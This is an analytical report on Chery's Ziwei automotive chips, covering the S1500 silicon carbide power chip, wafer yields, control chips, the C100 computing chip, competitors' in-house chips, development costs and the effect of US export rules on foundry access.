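Chery describes 1,500 volts as the highest voltage class in the car industry. BYD (2025) announced silicon carbide chips with the same rating on 17 March 2025, 19 months before Chery's conference. BYD said it had developed the chips itself and was already mass-producing them. They were part of a 1,000-volt platform for the Han L and Tang L, two cars due to launch that April. S&P Global (2025) also described the chips as developed in-house and their rating as a record for electric cars.

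By May 2026, 鉅亨網's *中國半導體展開「企業戰爭」* (2026) had described BYD's device as the first 1,500-volt automotive silicon carbide MOSFET fitted to cars in volume. Chery can therefore claim at most to have matched the highest class. This is consistent with the Chinese wording that IT之家 relayed from the conference, which says only that the S1500 supports the industry's highest automotive class.

Higher voltage ratings are common outside cars. The American maker Wolfspeed lists modules for 2,300 volts, and the Chinese company 清纯半导体 offers chips from 750 to 3,300 volts, according to 第三代半导体产业's *清纯半导体再获国际一流车企SiC MOSFET主驱量产项目定点！* (2026). The article says the company's volume products have passed the automotive test standard AEC-Q101, but it doesn't say whether these include the 3,300-volt chips, whose rating is higher than any current passenger car needs.

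### Current and resistance

A chip's resistance is its specific on-resistance divided by its area. At 2.0 mΩ·cm², a 5 by 5 millimetre chip has a resistance of 8 milliohms, and ten such chips in parallel have a combined resistance of 0.8 milliohms. A lower specific on-resistance lets a carmaker use less silicon carbide for the same current. The iXBT report gives the unit as milliohms per square centimetre, which would wrongly imply that a bigger chip has more resistance.

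The S1500's resistance is competitive. On 15 October 2026, five days before Chery's conference, the silicon carbide company YASC presented main-drive chips with resistances of 1.7 to 2.2 mΩ·cm² for 700-, 800- and 900-volt cars, according to 凤凰网汽车. The S1500 would be in the middle of this range, even though its voltage rating probably requires a thicker layer, which adds resistance. But resistance rises as a chip heats up, and Chery has not given the temperature for its figure. YASC has also published test results, including 3,000 hours under tightened conditions, while Chery has published none for the S1500.

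Chery has not said how long the module can deliver 1,450 amperes, or whether that figure is the current's peak or its effective value, which is about 30 per cent lower than the peak. If each switch consisted of ten such chips, it would produce about 1.7 kilowatts of heat at that current, and more once the chips were hot. That would be difficult to sustain, so the figure may apply only to short bursts of acceleration.

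Chery's ordinary cars need much less current. The electric Fulwin A8, a saloon that Chery registered in November 2026, has a 178-kilowatt motor, according to IT之家's *奇瑞风云 A8 纯电版新车申报*. Even in a 200-kilowatt motor on an 800-volt battery, the current would peak at only about 320 amperes at full power. By the same estimate, the current in the 580-kilowatt motor that BYD launched with its 1,500-volt chips would peak at about 750 amperes at 1,000 volts. Chery could use fewer chips per module in cheaper cars, which would reduce the cost.

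### Heat and short circuits

Conventional silicon chips work up to about 150 °C, according to ROHM, while silicon carbide can work above 200 °C. The modules in Wolfspeed's catalogue have limits of 150 or 175 °C, so Chery's 200 °C is high for a product. YASC claims the same limit for one of its module families, however. With coolant at 65 °C, raising the limit from 175 to 200 °C would let the same cooling path remove 23 per cent more heat. Chery could then run more current through each chip or fit a smaller cooler.

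The rest of the module also has to survive the heat. Chip, solder and ceramic expand by different amounts, so repeated heating and cooling can crack the joints between them. *A Review of SiC-MOSFET in Electric Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists reliability, heat removal and cost as the main technical challenges for such chips in cars. Running at 200 °C would also waste energy, because the chip's resistance is higher. The 200 °C limit is more useful as a reserve for steep climbs or a weak coolant pump than as a normal operating temperature.

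The short-circuit time matters if both switches of a pair turn on together or the motor's insulation fails. The full battery voltage is then across a conducting chip, and only the chip limits the current. At 1,000 volts and 1,000 amperes, the chip absorbs a megawatt. Over 2 microseconds, that puts 2 joules into a piece of silicon carbide weighing about a hundredth of a gram.

The inverter has to detect the fault and switch off within those 2 microseconds, whereas silicon IGBTs often tolerate 5 to 10. A motor-control loop like the one in the Texas Instruments design could use up most of the 2 microseconds, so a circuit close to the switch has to react by itself. Low on-resistance makes it harder to shut off in time, because a chip that conducts better usually also lets more current through in a short circuit. Chery could extend the limit by accepting a higher resistance, but the car would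 then lose more energy on every journey.

### Efficiency over a whole drive

At an output of 200 kilowatts, an inverter with 99.6 per cent efficiency loses about 0.8 kilowatts, and one with 99.0 per cent loses about 2 kilowatts. The more efficient inverter produces 60 per cent less heat and can have a smaller cooling system. But the 1.2 kilowatts saved is only 0.6 per cent of the power from the battery, so a car with a 500-kilometre range would gain about 3 kilometres if the difference were the same throughout the drive.

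The peak figure applies only at the best operating point. Some losses, such as the power for the control electronics, hardly change with load, so they take a larger share when the motor needs little power. Switching losses grow roughly in proportion to the current, and conduction losses with its square. Suppose, for example, that at a constant motor speed an inverter loses a fixed 0.1 kilowatts, plus 0.3 per cent of its output, plus an amount that grows with the square of the output and reaches 0.1 kilowatts at 200 kilowatts.

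| Output | Total loss | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kW | 0.80 kW | 99.6% |
| 50 kW | 0.26 kW | 99.5% |
| 15 kW | 0.15 kW | 99.0% |
| 5 kW | 0.12 kW | 97.8% |

A family car needs about 15 kilowatts at a steady 100 kilometres per hour and often less than 5 in town, so this inverter would run well below its peak efficiency most of the time. Efficiency would be even lower when the car pulls away, because the motor needs a large current for torque while it delivers little power.

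Light load is also where silicon carbide has its main advantage over an IGBT, which is why switching to it can add several per cent to a car's range even though peak efficiencies differ by much less. Buyers could better judge the S1500's benefit if Chery published the inverter's average efficiency over a standard driving cycle.

### What ASIL-D means for a power chip

A chip cannot prevent unwanted acceleration by itself. If a fault occurs, the inverter must enter a safe state, for example by opening all six switches. Opening them at high speed can be dangerous, because a permanent-magnet motor then acts as a generator and may push the voltage above the battery's. The inverter can instead turn on the three lower switches, which connects the motor's terminals to one another and keeps its current away from the battery.

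Either response depends on sensors, a microcontroller, the circuits that operate the switches and a power supply that still works. Texas Instruments notes that the microcontroller and switch drivers in its design comply with functional-safety standards. Chery would have to show that the complete system around the S1500 also complies. The extra sensors and backup circuits would add to the system's cost.

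ISO 26262's target for ASIL-D functions is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year total 400 million hours, so a drive system exactly at the limit would average four such failures a year across those cars.

### From six-inch to eight-inch wafers

Six-inch wafers are 150 millimetres across and eight-inch wafers 200 millimetres, so the larger ones have 1.78 times the area. They also waste a smaller share of it at the edge, where some of the square chips are incomplete. By a common estimate, a six-inch wafer holds about 640 chips of 5 by 5 millimetres and an eight-inch wafer about 1,170, or 1.83 times as many. Many production steps treat the whole wafer at once, so they cost less per chip on larger wafers.

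Defects reduce the gain. Manufacturers grow silicon carbide crystals slowly from vapour at over 2,000 °C, and it is harder to keep the temperature even across a larger crystal. If defects occur at random, the share of chips without one is

Y = e^(−D·A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A the chip's area. With half a defect per square centimetre, 88 per cent of these chips would work. If the new wafers started with one defect per square centimetre, the share would be 78 per cent, and the advantage would shrink from 1.83 to about 1.6 times as many working chips. Large chips suffer more. At one defect per square centimetre, only 37 per cent of chips with an area of 1 square centimetre would work.

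A 30 per cent cut in the cost of each chip is plausible on these numbers. With equal yields, Chery would achieve it if a finished eight-inch wafer cost at most 28 per cent more than a six-inch one. With the lower yield, the limit would be about 13 per cent. The saving is a much smaller share of the inverter's cost, because the inverter also needs a housing, capacitors, sensors and cooling.

Chery has probably not achieved the saving yet. TechNode presents it as a result of mass production, but cites IT之家, which says costs "can" fall by over 30 per cent. 闫 and iXBT also say that Chery expects lower costs. IT之家 mentions eight-inch wafers without naming the material, which may explain why iXBT called them silicon.

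Eight-inch production is no longer unusual. The Chinese companies SICC and TankeBlue were shipping eight-inch silicon carbide wafers in batches by June 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. Wolfspeed made its eight-inch wafers generally available in September 2025, and Infineon extended its supply contract with Wolfspeed from six-inch to eight-inch material in October 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *英飛凌攜Wolfspeed簽8吋SiC長約 支援電動車、AI資料中心需求*. In November, Infineon announced working silicon carbide chips on 300-millimetre wafers, which hold 2.3 times as many chips as eight-inch wafers, according to iXBT's *Карбид кремния переходит на новый формат* (2026). Infineon has not yet set a date for volume production.

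### Who might make the chips

Chery has not named the manufacturer of its wafers or of the S1500. The wafers in its announcement could be blank wafers, which a specialist cuts from a crystal, or wafers with finished chips on them. *奇瑞全球创新大会 紫微芯片首秀 凌霄eVTOL亮相* (搞机王腾霄, 2026), a blogger's report from the event, says that the S1500 has reached mass production on eight-inch wafers. IT之家 lists the chip and the wafers separately, so the blogger may have merged two statements.

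YASC is the most obvious candidate to make the S1500. Huang and Chen report in *China-based YASC building SiC production capacity, luring automotive partnerships* that YASC has a factory in Wuhu, Chery's home city, and formed a partnership with Chery in 2023. In February 2026 Internet Info Agency reported that Qichen Zhilian Fund, a Chery investment vehicle, had joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan for YASC. There is no direct evidence that YASC makes the chip, but Chery would have good reason to use a nearby supplier it has invested in.

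YASC's known capacity does not quite fit the announcement. Gasgoo's *YASC Completes Over 1 Billion Yuan A+ Round* gives a total of 420,000 wafers a year. A newer factory in Wuhan accounts for 360,000 of these, all six-inch. That leaves 60,000 wafers, of unstated size, for the Wuhu plant, which was already at full capacity. The Wuhan output is supposed to supply 1.44 million cars, or four per wafer. At that rate, an eight-inch wafer would supply about seven cars, and Chery would need about 70,000 wafers a year for 500,000 cars, more than the Wuhu plant's whole output.

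Other carmakers get their power chips in different ways. BYD makes 70 to 90 per cent of the main power devices it needs and handles everything from wafer manufacturing to packaging, according to 鉅亨網. Li Auto works with the chip manufacturer 芯联集成, and the two celebrated their first eight-inch silicon carbide wafer in September 2026, Yicai reported. Chery could likewise have designed its "in-house" power chip and had another company make it.

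### The M series and the chip packages

Vehicle-control chips are usually microcontrollers, which combine a small processor, memory, timers and connections for sensors and motors on one chip. They are much slower than a central computer like the C100, but they respond within a fixed time. In a power window, for example, the microcontroller measures the motor's current many times a second. If the glass hits a child's hand, the current rises and the chip reverses the motor. If the chip reacts within 10 milliseconds, glass moving at 10 centimetres per second travels only 1 millimetre further.

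A chip that controls brakes or steering also has to detect its own errors. Many safety microcontrollers have two cores that run the same instructions and a circuit that compares the results. If the results differ, the chip switches to a safe state. The second core adds cost but not speed, so a carmaker would not normally pay for it in a seat heater.

搞机王腾霄 describes the M series as automotive-grade control chips and mentions body control, which covers things like doors, windows and lights. Chery's launch text, published by 潇湘晨报网, lists precise control as one of the Ziwei family's three strengths. Neither source gives a processor type, safety class or production date. An M-series chip might also calculate the switching times for an S1500 inverter, which would link the two series, but Chery has not said so.

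Chery may have developed the M series with a partner. In January 2026 it signed an agreement with the Chinese chip company GigaDevice, which had by then shipped more than 8 million automotive microcontrollers. Under the agreement, GigaDevice supplies chips and Chery helps define them, according to Internet Info Agency. No published source links the agreement to the M series.

The five package families are just as poorly documented, and IT之家 does not report which chips they are for. A package houses and connects a chip and carries away its heat. A range covering all of Chery's vehicles would fit power modules best, because cars differ widely in motor power and voltage, but it could also include packages for the C and M series.

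YASC's October launch shows how much a package can contribute. Its new module embeds the chips in a circuit board. The company says that, compared with a conventional package, this halves volume and weight, lowers switching loss by 20 per cent and reduces stray inductance by 75 per cent, to 0.9 nanohenries. Lower inductance reduces the voltage spike, so engineers can switch faster or leave less margin. In another of its modules, a different soldering process keeps the chips more than 25 °C cooler at full load. If Chery's packages are similarly good, they could matter as much for the inverter as the S1500's on-resistance.

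### The 48-volt system

An electric car has a high-voltage circuit for the motor and a low-voltage one, traditionally at 12 volts, for lights, computers, steering and brakes. Chery's new low-voltage circuit runs at 48 volts and can deliver up to 15 kilowatts, according to 闫. Delivering 15 kilowatts takes 313 amperes at 48 volts, compared with 1,250 at 12 volts. With a quarter of the current, a wire of the same length could have a sixteenth of the cross-section without losing more power. The actual saving is 6 kilograms of copper per car, which is less than that ratio suggests because very thin wires break easily and many wires carry only signals.

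Electric brakes, steering motors and active suspension can all draw high power at once, for example when a car swerves and brakes. A 48-volt supply can power them through thinner cables than a 12-volt system would need. It also stays below the 60-volt level above which cars need special protection against electric shock. The voltage is far too low to need silicon carbide switches like the S1500, though the converter that feeds the system from the main battery could use them.

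闫 reports that the system meets ASIL-D. The rating matters most in cars with no mechanical link between the pedal and the brakes, where a power failure would leave the driver without normal braking. A short circuit in the main supply must not pull down the voltage in the backup, but Chery has not described how its system separates the two supplies.

Each of the system's 16 smart controllers would normally contain at least one microcontroller, so M-series chips would be a natural fit. If all 2.2 million cars that Chery's group sold in the first nine months of 2026 had used this system, they would have needed 35 million such chips. But Chery showed a 48-volt platform at the Beijing motor show in April 2026, according to Internet Info Agency, six months before it presented the M series. It may therefore have designed the platform around other companies' microcontrollers, and replacing them would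 require new software tests for every controller.

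## Chery's present chip suppliers and the case for designing its own

Chery buys the computing chips for its current cars from Horizon Robotics, Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek. The C100 could replace some of these purchases from 2027, but it would pay for itself only if enough Chery cars need such a powerful chip. Chery also has to find a factory that is allowed to make it, and new US export rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 made this harder.

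### The chips in Chery's current cars

The iCar V25, an SUV that Chery launched in China in November 2026, uses a Journey 6P chip from the Beijing company Horizon Robotics for driver assistance. Tamindir's *Chery'nin Yeni SUV Modeli, 449 Beygir Gücü Üretiyor* gives the chip's speed as 560 TOPS and the car's introductory price as 119,800 yuan. According to Yao's *Horizon Robotics Sets Sights on Overtaking Nvidia in Autonomous Vehicle Silicon* (2026), Horizon's chief executive puts the company's share of the Chinese market for passenger-car driving chips at 32 per cent, ahead of Nvidia's 29 per cent. Nvidia still leads in chips for city navigation.

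Chery also uses Nvidia chips. The Falcon 700 system in the 2027 Exeed Exlantix ES runs on an Nvidia Orin-Y, according to *Chery оснастила Exeed Exlantix ES 2027 года 26 датчиками* (2026). Falcon 700 is rated by Chery at up to 560 TOPS, the same figure as the Journey 6P, so Chery probably uses chips from both makers in this tier.

The Fulwin A9 has a cabin chip numbered 8155, and its higher trims have a 3-nanometre chip numbered 8678, IT之家 reported on 23 November. The 8155 is from the third generation of Qualcomm's cockpit platform. Qualcomm (2020) announced that generation for a car from Chery's Jetour brand, so the two companies have worked together for at least six years. IT之家 does not name the maker of the 8678, which is most likely MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that numbers many of its chips in this style and supplies another Fulwin model.

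| Car | Task | Chip | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCar V25 | Driving | Journey 6P | Horizon Robotics |
| Exeed Exlantix ES | Driving | Orin-Y | Nvidia |
| Exeed Exlantix ES | Cabin | Snapdragon 8295P | Qualcomm |
| Fulwin A9 | Cabin | 8155 | Qualcomm |
| Fulwin A9, higher trims | Cabin | 8678 | Probably MediaTek |
| Fulwin T9L | Cabin | Dimensity Cockpit S1 Ultra | MediaTek |

The MediaTek chip in the T9L can run language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters in the car, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Chery aims for the C100 to run models with 77 times as many parameters.

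XHEART, a Chinese chip company, is set to become Chery's fifth supplier. 新浪汽车's *长鑫、奇瑞，入股物理AI算力芯片公司* (2026) reports that Chery increased its stake in the company in October 2026 and that XHEART's X7 chip will go into some of Chery's electric, hybrid and petrol cars. The X7 is for city driver assistance and for Level 3 and 4 cars. XHEART has raised about 5 billion yuan in total and works with Momenta, which already supplies driving software to Chery. The X7 may compete with the C100, which Chery presented in the same month that it increased its stake.

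### The partnership with Nvidia

On 23 April 2026, six months before the conference, Chery announced that it would develop physical AI with Nvidia. *Nvidia, China's Chery Auto Ally on Physical AI* (Ge, 2026) lists driving, the cabin and robots as the partnership's three fields.

Chery will use Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion to design Level 3 and Level 4 cars for the Chinese market. Hyperion is a reference design that carmakers can adapt, with a computer, sensors and basic software that Nvidia has matched to one another. Chery is to write its own driving software with Nvidia's tools and train the models on Nvidia's infrastructure, according to Internet Info Agency. For robots, it will use Nvidia's Jetson computers, the Isaac Sim simulator and GR00T, a development platform for humanoids.

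The agreement with Huawei's Yinwang overlaps with Chery's plans for Ziwei. A computer as powerful as the C100 would be most useful in a Level 3 or Level 4 car, and Chery has now announced three routes to such cars in China: Nvidia's platform, the Yinwang agreement and its own chip. It has not said which models will use which.

The C100 is an inference chip for vehicles. Even if every Chery had one, the company would still need data-centre chips, which Nvidia could supply, to train the models.

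### How bought and in-house chips could coexist

钛媒体's *车企自研芯片开始外供，能否打开新市场？* (2026) points out that carmakers that design their own chips still buy chips from others. Chery could put Horizon chips in ordinary cars and the C100 in robotaxis and expensive models. It could also use the C100 for driving and keep a Qualcomm or MediaTek chip for the screens. A separate cabin chip would give up part of the benefit of central computing, but it comes with software for displays, sound and phone connections that has been tested over years.

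Chery could also use bought chips as a backup. If the C100 arrives a year late, a car designed for it could launch with an Nvidia computer instead. The two chips would not fit the same circuit board, so Chery would have to replace the whole computer and design the car from the start with space, cooling and connectors for either one.

Each additional type of chip makes the software more expensive. Engineers have to translate every neural network for the chip, often convert its parameters to another number format, and check that the car still behaves as before. Small rounding differences can change a decision when two manoeuvres have almost the same score. With monthly updates, Chery would test 12 combinations of software and chip a year for one chip and 36 for three.

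An in-house chip can save a carmaker money even on cars that do not use it, because a supplier is more likely to lower its price if the customer has an alternative. If Chery bought 500,000 driving chips a year and got 300 yuan off each, it would save 150 million yuan a year. The threat of switching works only if the supplier believes the in-house chip is nearly ready, which gives a carmaker a reason to present it early.

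### Other carmakers' computing chips

Several of Chery's competitors are further ahead in developing their own chips. Gasgoo's *From Price Shocks to Self-Reliance* (2026) reports that NIO had delivered more than 250,000 of its Shenji NX9031 chips by the time it released its first-quarter 2026 results. XPeng uses its Turing chip throughout its range and has won a production contract from Volkswagen. Li Auto's Mach M100 is in six models, according to IT之家 (2026).

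Liu (2026) reports in *Smart-driving chips* that BYD's Xuanji A3 was in mass production by June. Xiaomi has finished validating its Xring D100 and plans commercial use in 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Xiaomi unveils Xring D100 smart-driving chip for 2027 commercial use*.

| Chip | Process | TOPS per chip | Status | Volume or outside customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIO Shenji NX9031 | 5 nm | Over 1,000 | In cars | Over 250,000 delivered |
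| XPeng Turing | No figure found | 750 | In cars | Contract with Volkswagen |
| Li Auto Mach M100 | 5 nm | 1,280 | In cars | No figure found |
| BYD Xuanji A3 | 4 nm | Over 700 | In mass production | No figure found |
| Xiaomi Xring D100 | 3 nm | Not published | Validated, planned for 2027 | None yet |
| Chery Ziwei C100 | Not published | 1,200 | Planned for 2027 | None yet |

By stated TOPS, the C100 would be one of the fastest chips in this group, but not all makers count TOPS the same way, and XPeng's figure is for what it calls effective computing power. The number of chips per car also differs. BYD combines three Xuanji A3s to exceed 2,100 TOPS, while Chery would need two C100s to reach 2,400.

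Xiaomi is the most useful comparison for Chery's schedule, because both companies are aiming for 2027. When Xiaomi presented the D100 in August 2026, it had working chips and had finished validating them. Chery has not reported any samples of the C100.

### What Li Auto has disclosed about the Mach M100

Li Auto has documented its chip far better than Chery has. *M100* (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for ISCA, a leading conference on computer architecture, gives the chip's manufacturer and process (TSMC's N5A), its area (399.8 square millimetres), its memory (64 GB at 273 GB/s), and the layout of its NPU down to the individual arithmetic units.

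A conventional processor works through a list of instructions and keeps recently used data in caches for possible reuse. The M100 has a dataflow design, in which a unit starts work as soon as its input arrives. Suppose one unit filters a camera image and another detects edges in the result. The first unit writes a strip of the filtered image into a shared buffer and raises a counter. The second unit monitors that counter, processes the strip and raises its own counter to signal that the space is free. Both units can then work on different strips at the same time.

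This works well for neural networks because their calculations follow a regular pattern. The compiler, the program that translates a network for the chip, can plan most of the data movement in advance. The chip then needs less circuitry for caches and scheduling, which leaves more area for arithmetic. The drawback is a more complicated compiler, which Li Auto has to maintain itself.

The paper does not give a TOPS figure, but it contains enough detail to check the 1,280 that Li Auto advertises. The NPU has 14 clusters of 4 blocks. Each block has an array of 8 by 64 units, and each unit does 4 multiplications and additions per clock cycle with 8-bit numbers. That makes

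56 × 8 × 64 × 4 × 2 ≈ 229,000 operations per cycle

where the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. To reach 1,280 TOPS, the array would have to run at 5.6 billion cycles per second, several times the usual speed of such chips. At a more typical 1.4 billion cycles, it would reach about 320 TOPS. The advertised figure is four times as high, which would fit a count in 4-bit numbers with sparsity, though Li Auto does not confirm this.

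A test in the paper supports the lower figure. The M100 processed 1,024 input tokens with LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in 79 milliseconds at 8-bit precision. That takes about 14 trillion operations, so the chip achieved roughly 180 TOPS. Xie and colleagues used 12 of the chip's 14 clusters because Li Auto accepts chips with up to two defective clusters.

Li Auto compared its M100 at equal power with Nvidia's Thor-U, which has the same memory bandwidth and a slightly larger area. The M100 ran the perception part of UniAD, a published driving model, at 30 frames per second with only 8 clusters, while the Thor-U managed 7.9 frames per second. Li Auto adapted the software for both chips and knows its own much better, so an experienced Nvidia team might narrow the gap. Still, the nearly fourfold lead suggests that designing a chip for driving software can bring a real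 gain.

The advantage disappeared when the chips generated text. Each token took 21 milliseconds on the M100 and 20 on the Thor-U, because both read the model from equally fast memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 3.5 GB, which would take 13 milliseconds to read at the full 273 GB/s, so the M100 reached about 60 per cent of the ideal speed. If the C100 reached the same percentage, a dense model with 100 billion parameters would need about 140 milliseconds per token instead of the theoretical 83.

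Even this paper leaves out the M100's power consumption and price. But an outsider can use it to test Li Auto's claims, which is not yet possible for the C100.

### Why carmakers design their own chips

Cost is the most direct reason for Chery to design its own chips. NIO once spent 300 million dollars (about 2 billion yuan) a year on Nvidia chips. A NIO vice president told a forum in June 2026 that the company's own chip had already saved it a lot of money, Gasgoo reports.

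The price of a bought chip includes the supplier's development costs and profit, which can be much larger than the cost of manufacturing. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 chips the size of the M100. If a finished wafer cost 120,000 yuan and 80 per cent of the chips worked, each working chip would cost a little over 1,000 yuan before packaging and testing. The wafer price and yield are assumptions, because carmakers keep such figures secret.

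A carmaker that designs its own chip can also match it to its driving software, choosing how much area to give to arithmetic, memory and camera processing. Nvidia serves many customers, so its chips contain functions that any one carmaker may never use. But a chip takes longer to develop than a driving model. Li Auto started designing the M100 in 2022 and put it into cars in 2026, and the leading driving models changed greatly in those four years. The chip therefore has to be flexible enough to run models that don't exist yet, which limits how closely it can fit today's models.

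The third reason is security of supply. A missing chip can stop a production line, and a customer has little influence over a supplier's schedule. A carmaker that designs its own chip can decide when the next version should be ready, but it still depends on factories and memory makers. Gasgoo reports that memory prices have risen by 180 per cent, which affects any computer, whoever designed its processor. A chip for a model with 100 billion parameters needs so much memory that it could make Chery more vulnerable to such price rises.

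Some in the industry are not convinced that carmakers should design their own chips. Gasgoo quotes one executive whose company has given up making chips. Another executive it quotes puts the cost of a powerful chip at more than 1 billion yuan and advises carmakers to base the decision on how many cars would use it.

A carmaker that designs its own chip has to keep spending after the design is finished. It needs a compiler, drivers, safety software and developer tools, and has to update them for as long as the cars are on the road. When a carmaker buys a chip, it shares the cost of this work with the supplier's other customers. Xie and colleagues attribute the Thor-U's small lead in generating text largely to the effort put into tuning open models for Nvidia hardware. A carmaker with its own chip has to do that tuning itself.

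### How many cars would cover the cost

If a chip costs F yuan to develop and U yuan a year to support for T years, and saves s yuan per car, it breaks even after

n = (F + U·T) / s

cars. At an assumed saving of 2,000 yuan, development costs of 1 billion yuan alone require 500,000 cars. Support can double that. A team of 300 engineers at 700,000 yuan each per year would cost about another billion over five years.

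| Saving per car | Total cost of 1 billion yuan | Total cost of 2 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yuan | 1,000,000 cars | 2,000,000 cars |
| 2,000 yuan | 500,000 cars | 1,000,000 cars |
| 5,000 yuan | 200,000 cars | 400,000 cars |

A carmaker can save at most the price of the chip it no longer buys. NIO had put four Nvidia chips in each car, so it could save a lot. If 300 million dollars covered 150,000 cars, that would be about 13,600 yuan per car. Chery can save less on a cheap model with a single modest chip.

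Chery's group sells about 2.9 million cars a year at its 2026 pace, so 500,000 cars would be only 4 per cent of its sales over four years. But the group sells seven in ten of its cars abroad, where city navigation often lacks approval or suitable maps. The same 500,000 would be about 14 per cent of its sales in China over that period.

Few of these need a C100 today. The iCar V25 has 560 TOPS, less than half the peak rate of one C100. Among Chery's current tiers, only Falcon 900, with up to 2,000 TOPS for Level 3 driving, needs computing power comparable to the C100's. If Chery reaches its target of 100,000 robotaxis by 2030 and uses the C100 in all of them, they would make up a fifth of the 500,000 cars.

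Chery could break even sooner with a smaller chip that reuses most of the design. A version with a quarter of the NPU and a narrower memory connection would suit ordinary cars, and the same compiler could serve both chips. The name "C series" leaves room for a smaller version, but Chery has presented only the C100. Chery could also use the chips in its robots, although AiMOGA's 3,000 deliveries are few compared with half a million cars.

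Selling chips to other companies would help too. NIO expects such sales to bring in several hundred million yuan in 2026, according to 钛媒体. Li Auto's chip subsidiary raised 1.625 billion yuan in its first funding round and also wants outside customers, but has no operating revenue yet. Rival carmakers may hesitate to buy, because adapting a chip can mean revealing their software and sensor plans to a competitor. Robot makers have less reason to worry about that, but would have to convert their software.

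Chip development can cost far more than 1 billion yuan. Stumpf's *Xiaomi Unveils Custom Chip For Driver-Assist Features* reports that Xiaomi has put more than 3 billion dollars into its new chips. At 2,000 yuan per car, recovering that sum would take 10 million cars. Xiaomi can spread the cost over phones and other devices because some of the chips are for those products. Chery has no phone business, and it has not published a budget for Ziwei.

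### What "independently controlled" can mean

Chery calls the Ziwei chips "independently developed and controlled". No carmaker makes every part of an advanced chip itself, so the phrase can mean several things.

A carmaker that wants its own chip can do as little as write the specification and leave the rest to a chip company. A carmaker with more expertise designs the circuits that matter most to it, usually the NPU, and licenses others. For the M100, Li Auto developed the NPU and licensed the 24 main processor cores from Arm, the smaller cores that direct the NPU's work from SiFive, and part of the network that connects them from Arteris. TSMC manufactures the chip.

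Engineers also need design software to turn a circuit description into a layout with billions of transistors. Three companies with strong ties to the United States dominate this market, and in mid-2025 the US government blocked sales of such software to China for several weeks. Memory is another dependency. The Chinese memory maker CXMT owns shares in XHEART, which may help XHEART get better prices and supply.

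The effect of losing one of these suppliers would depend on what it provides. If a company stopped licensing processor cores to Chery, Chery could probably keep producing the finished design but would have a problem with the next one. If the factory stopped making the chips, deliveries would end when stocks ran out. Moving a design to another factory usually takes more than a year, because each manufacturing process has its own layout rules and the new chips have to pass the automotive tests again.

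Independence is easier with simpler chips. Dongfeng, a state-owned carmaker, led development of the DF30, a control chip with cores based on RISC-V, an instruction set with no licence fee. A Chinese factory makes the chip in a 40-nanometre process, and it meets ASIL-D, according to 钛媒体. Dongfeng is already installing it in production cars. Chery's M series could follow the same path, but a 40-nanometre process is far too coarse for the C100.

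### Foundries and the US export rules

Chery has no factory for advanced logic chips, so it needs a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs, to make the C100. The most capable foundries, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, use American technology, so they must follow US export rules.

The current restrictions build on the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It required a foundry to presume that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or finer process was an advanced computing chip that needed a licence. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes three ways to overcome the presumption. A designer with approved or authorised status could attest that the chip was below the performance limit.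 Alternatively, the foundry could package the chip outside China and verify its transistor count, or an approved packaging company could do so.

The new rule of November 2026 closes the routes that let Chinese designers rely on transistor counts. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) explains that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can now overcome the presumption only if it has approved or authorised status. Authorised status is open only to designers from Taiwan and certain groups of countries that do not include China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chinese companies therefore need approved status, but the US list of approved designers contains no company from mainland China.

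TSMC has told affected customers that it will halt orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtain a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Samsung has also paused some shipments, as 世界新聞網's *傳美出口管制新規衝擊* (2026) reports. The US rule extends beyond data-centre chips, and a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* mentions autonomous driving.

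The rule therefore applies to chips already in cars on the road. TSMC makes Li Auto's M100 on a 5-nanometre process. Li Auto's chief technology officer spoke about the chip at a TSMC event in Beijing on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. There is no published report on whether Li Auto has a licence for further deliveries.

The C100's own performance could also be a problem. Since 2023 the US has measured chips by total processing performance, which is TOPS without sparsity multiplied by the number of bits, and that year it set the limit at 4,800. If one C100 reaches 1,200 TOPS with 8-bit numbers and without sparsity, it scores 9,600, twice the limit. If the figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, it scores 2,400. Chery would then have a better argument for a licence, but under the new rule the foundry still could not clear the chip without one.

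Chery has several options, each with a drawback:

| Option | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| TSMC or Samsung with a US licence | Uncertain outcome and waiting time |
| TSMC at 28 or 40 nanometres | Far too few transistors per chip |
| A mainland foundry such as SMIC | Scarce capacity and less efficient processes |
| A chip from an approved designer | Less control over the design |

According to 世界新聞網, an industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably grant licences for phone chips, but that the delays would seriously disrupt production. Chips for ordinary driver assistance might be treated similarly, but Washington could be stricter about a chip for models with 100 billion parameters.

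TSMC's older processes, which Chinese designers can still use without a licence, are no real alternative. A 5-nanometre process fits about ten times as many transistors into the same area as a 28-nanometre one. At 28 nanometres, a chip like the M100 would cover some 4,000 square millimetres, more than four times the largest area that standard equipment can expose at once. TSMC's plant in Nanjing would not help either. Asia Financial's *TSMC, Korean Firms 'Can Send Chipmaking Tools to China Plants'* reports that it makes 16-nanometre and older chips, so even its most advanced process falls under the presumption.

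SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China, can make 7-nanometre chips and does not need American permission to sell them to Chery. But SMIC is short of capacity, according to 世界新聞網, and Chery would compete with makers of phone and data-centre chips for what there is. A 7-nanometre C100 would also be larger and use more power than a 5-nanometre one. Xiaomi's 3-nanometre chip does not show that Chery has a better domestic option. Stumpf writes that it was built in mainland China, but *TSMC siết đơn chip Trung Quốc, Xiaomi và OPPO bị ảnh hưởng?* describes TSMC as the presumed manufacturer of Xiaomi's Xring chips. Neither company has confirmed this.

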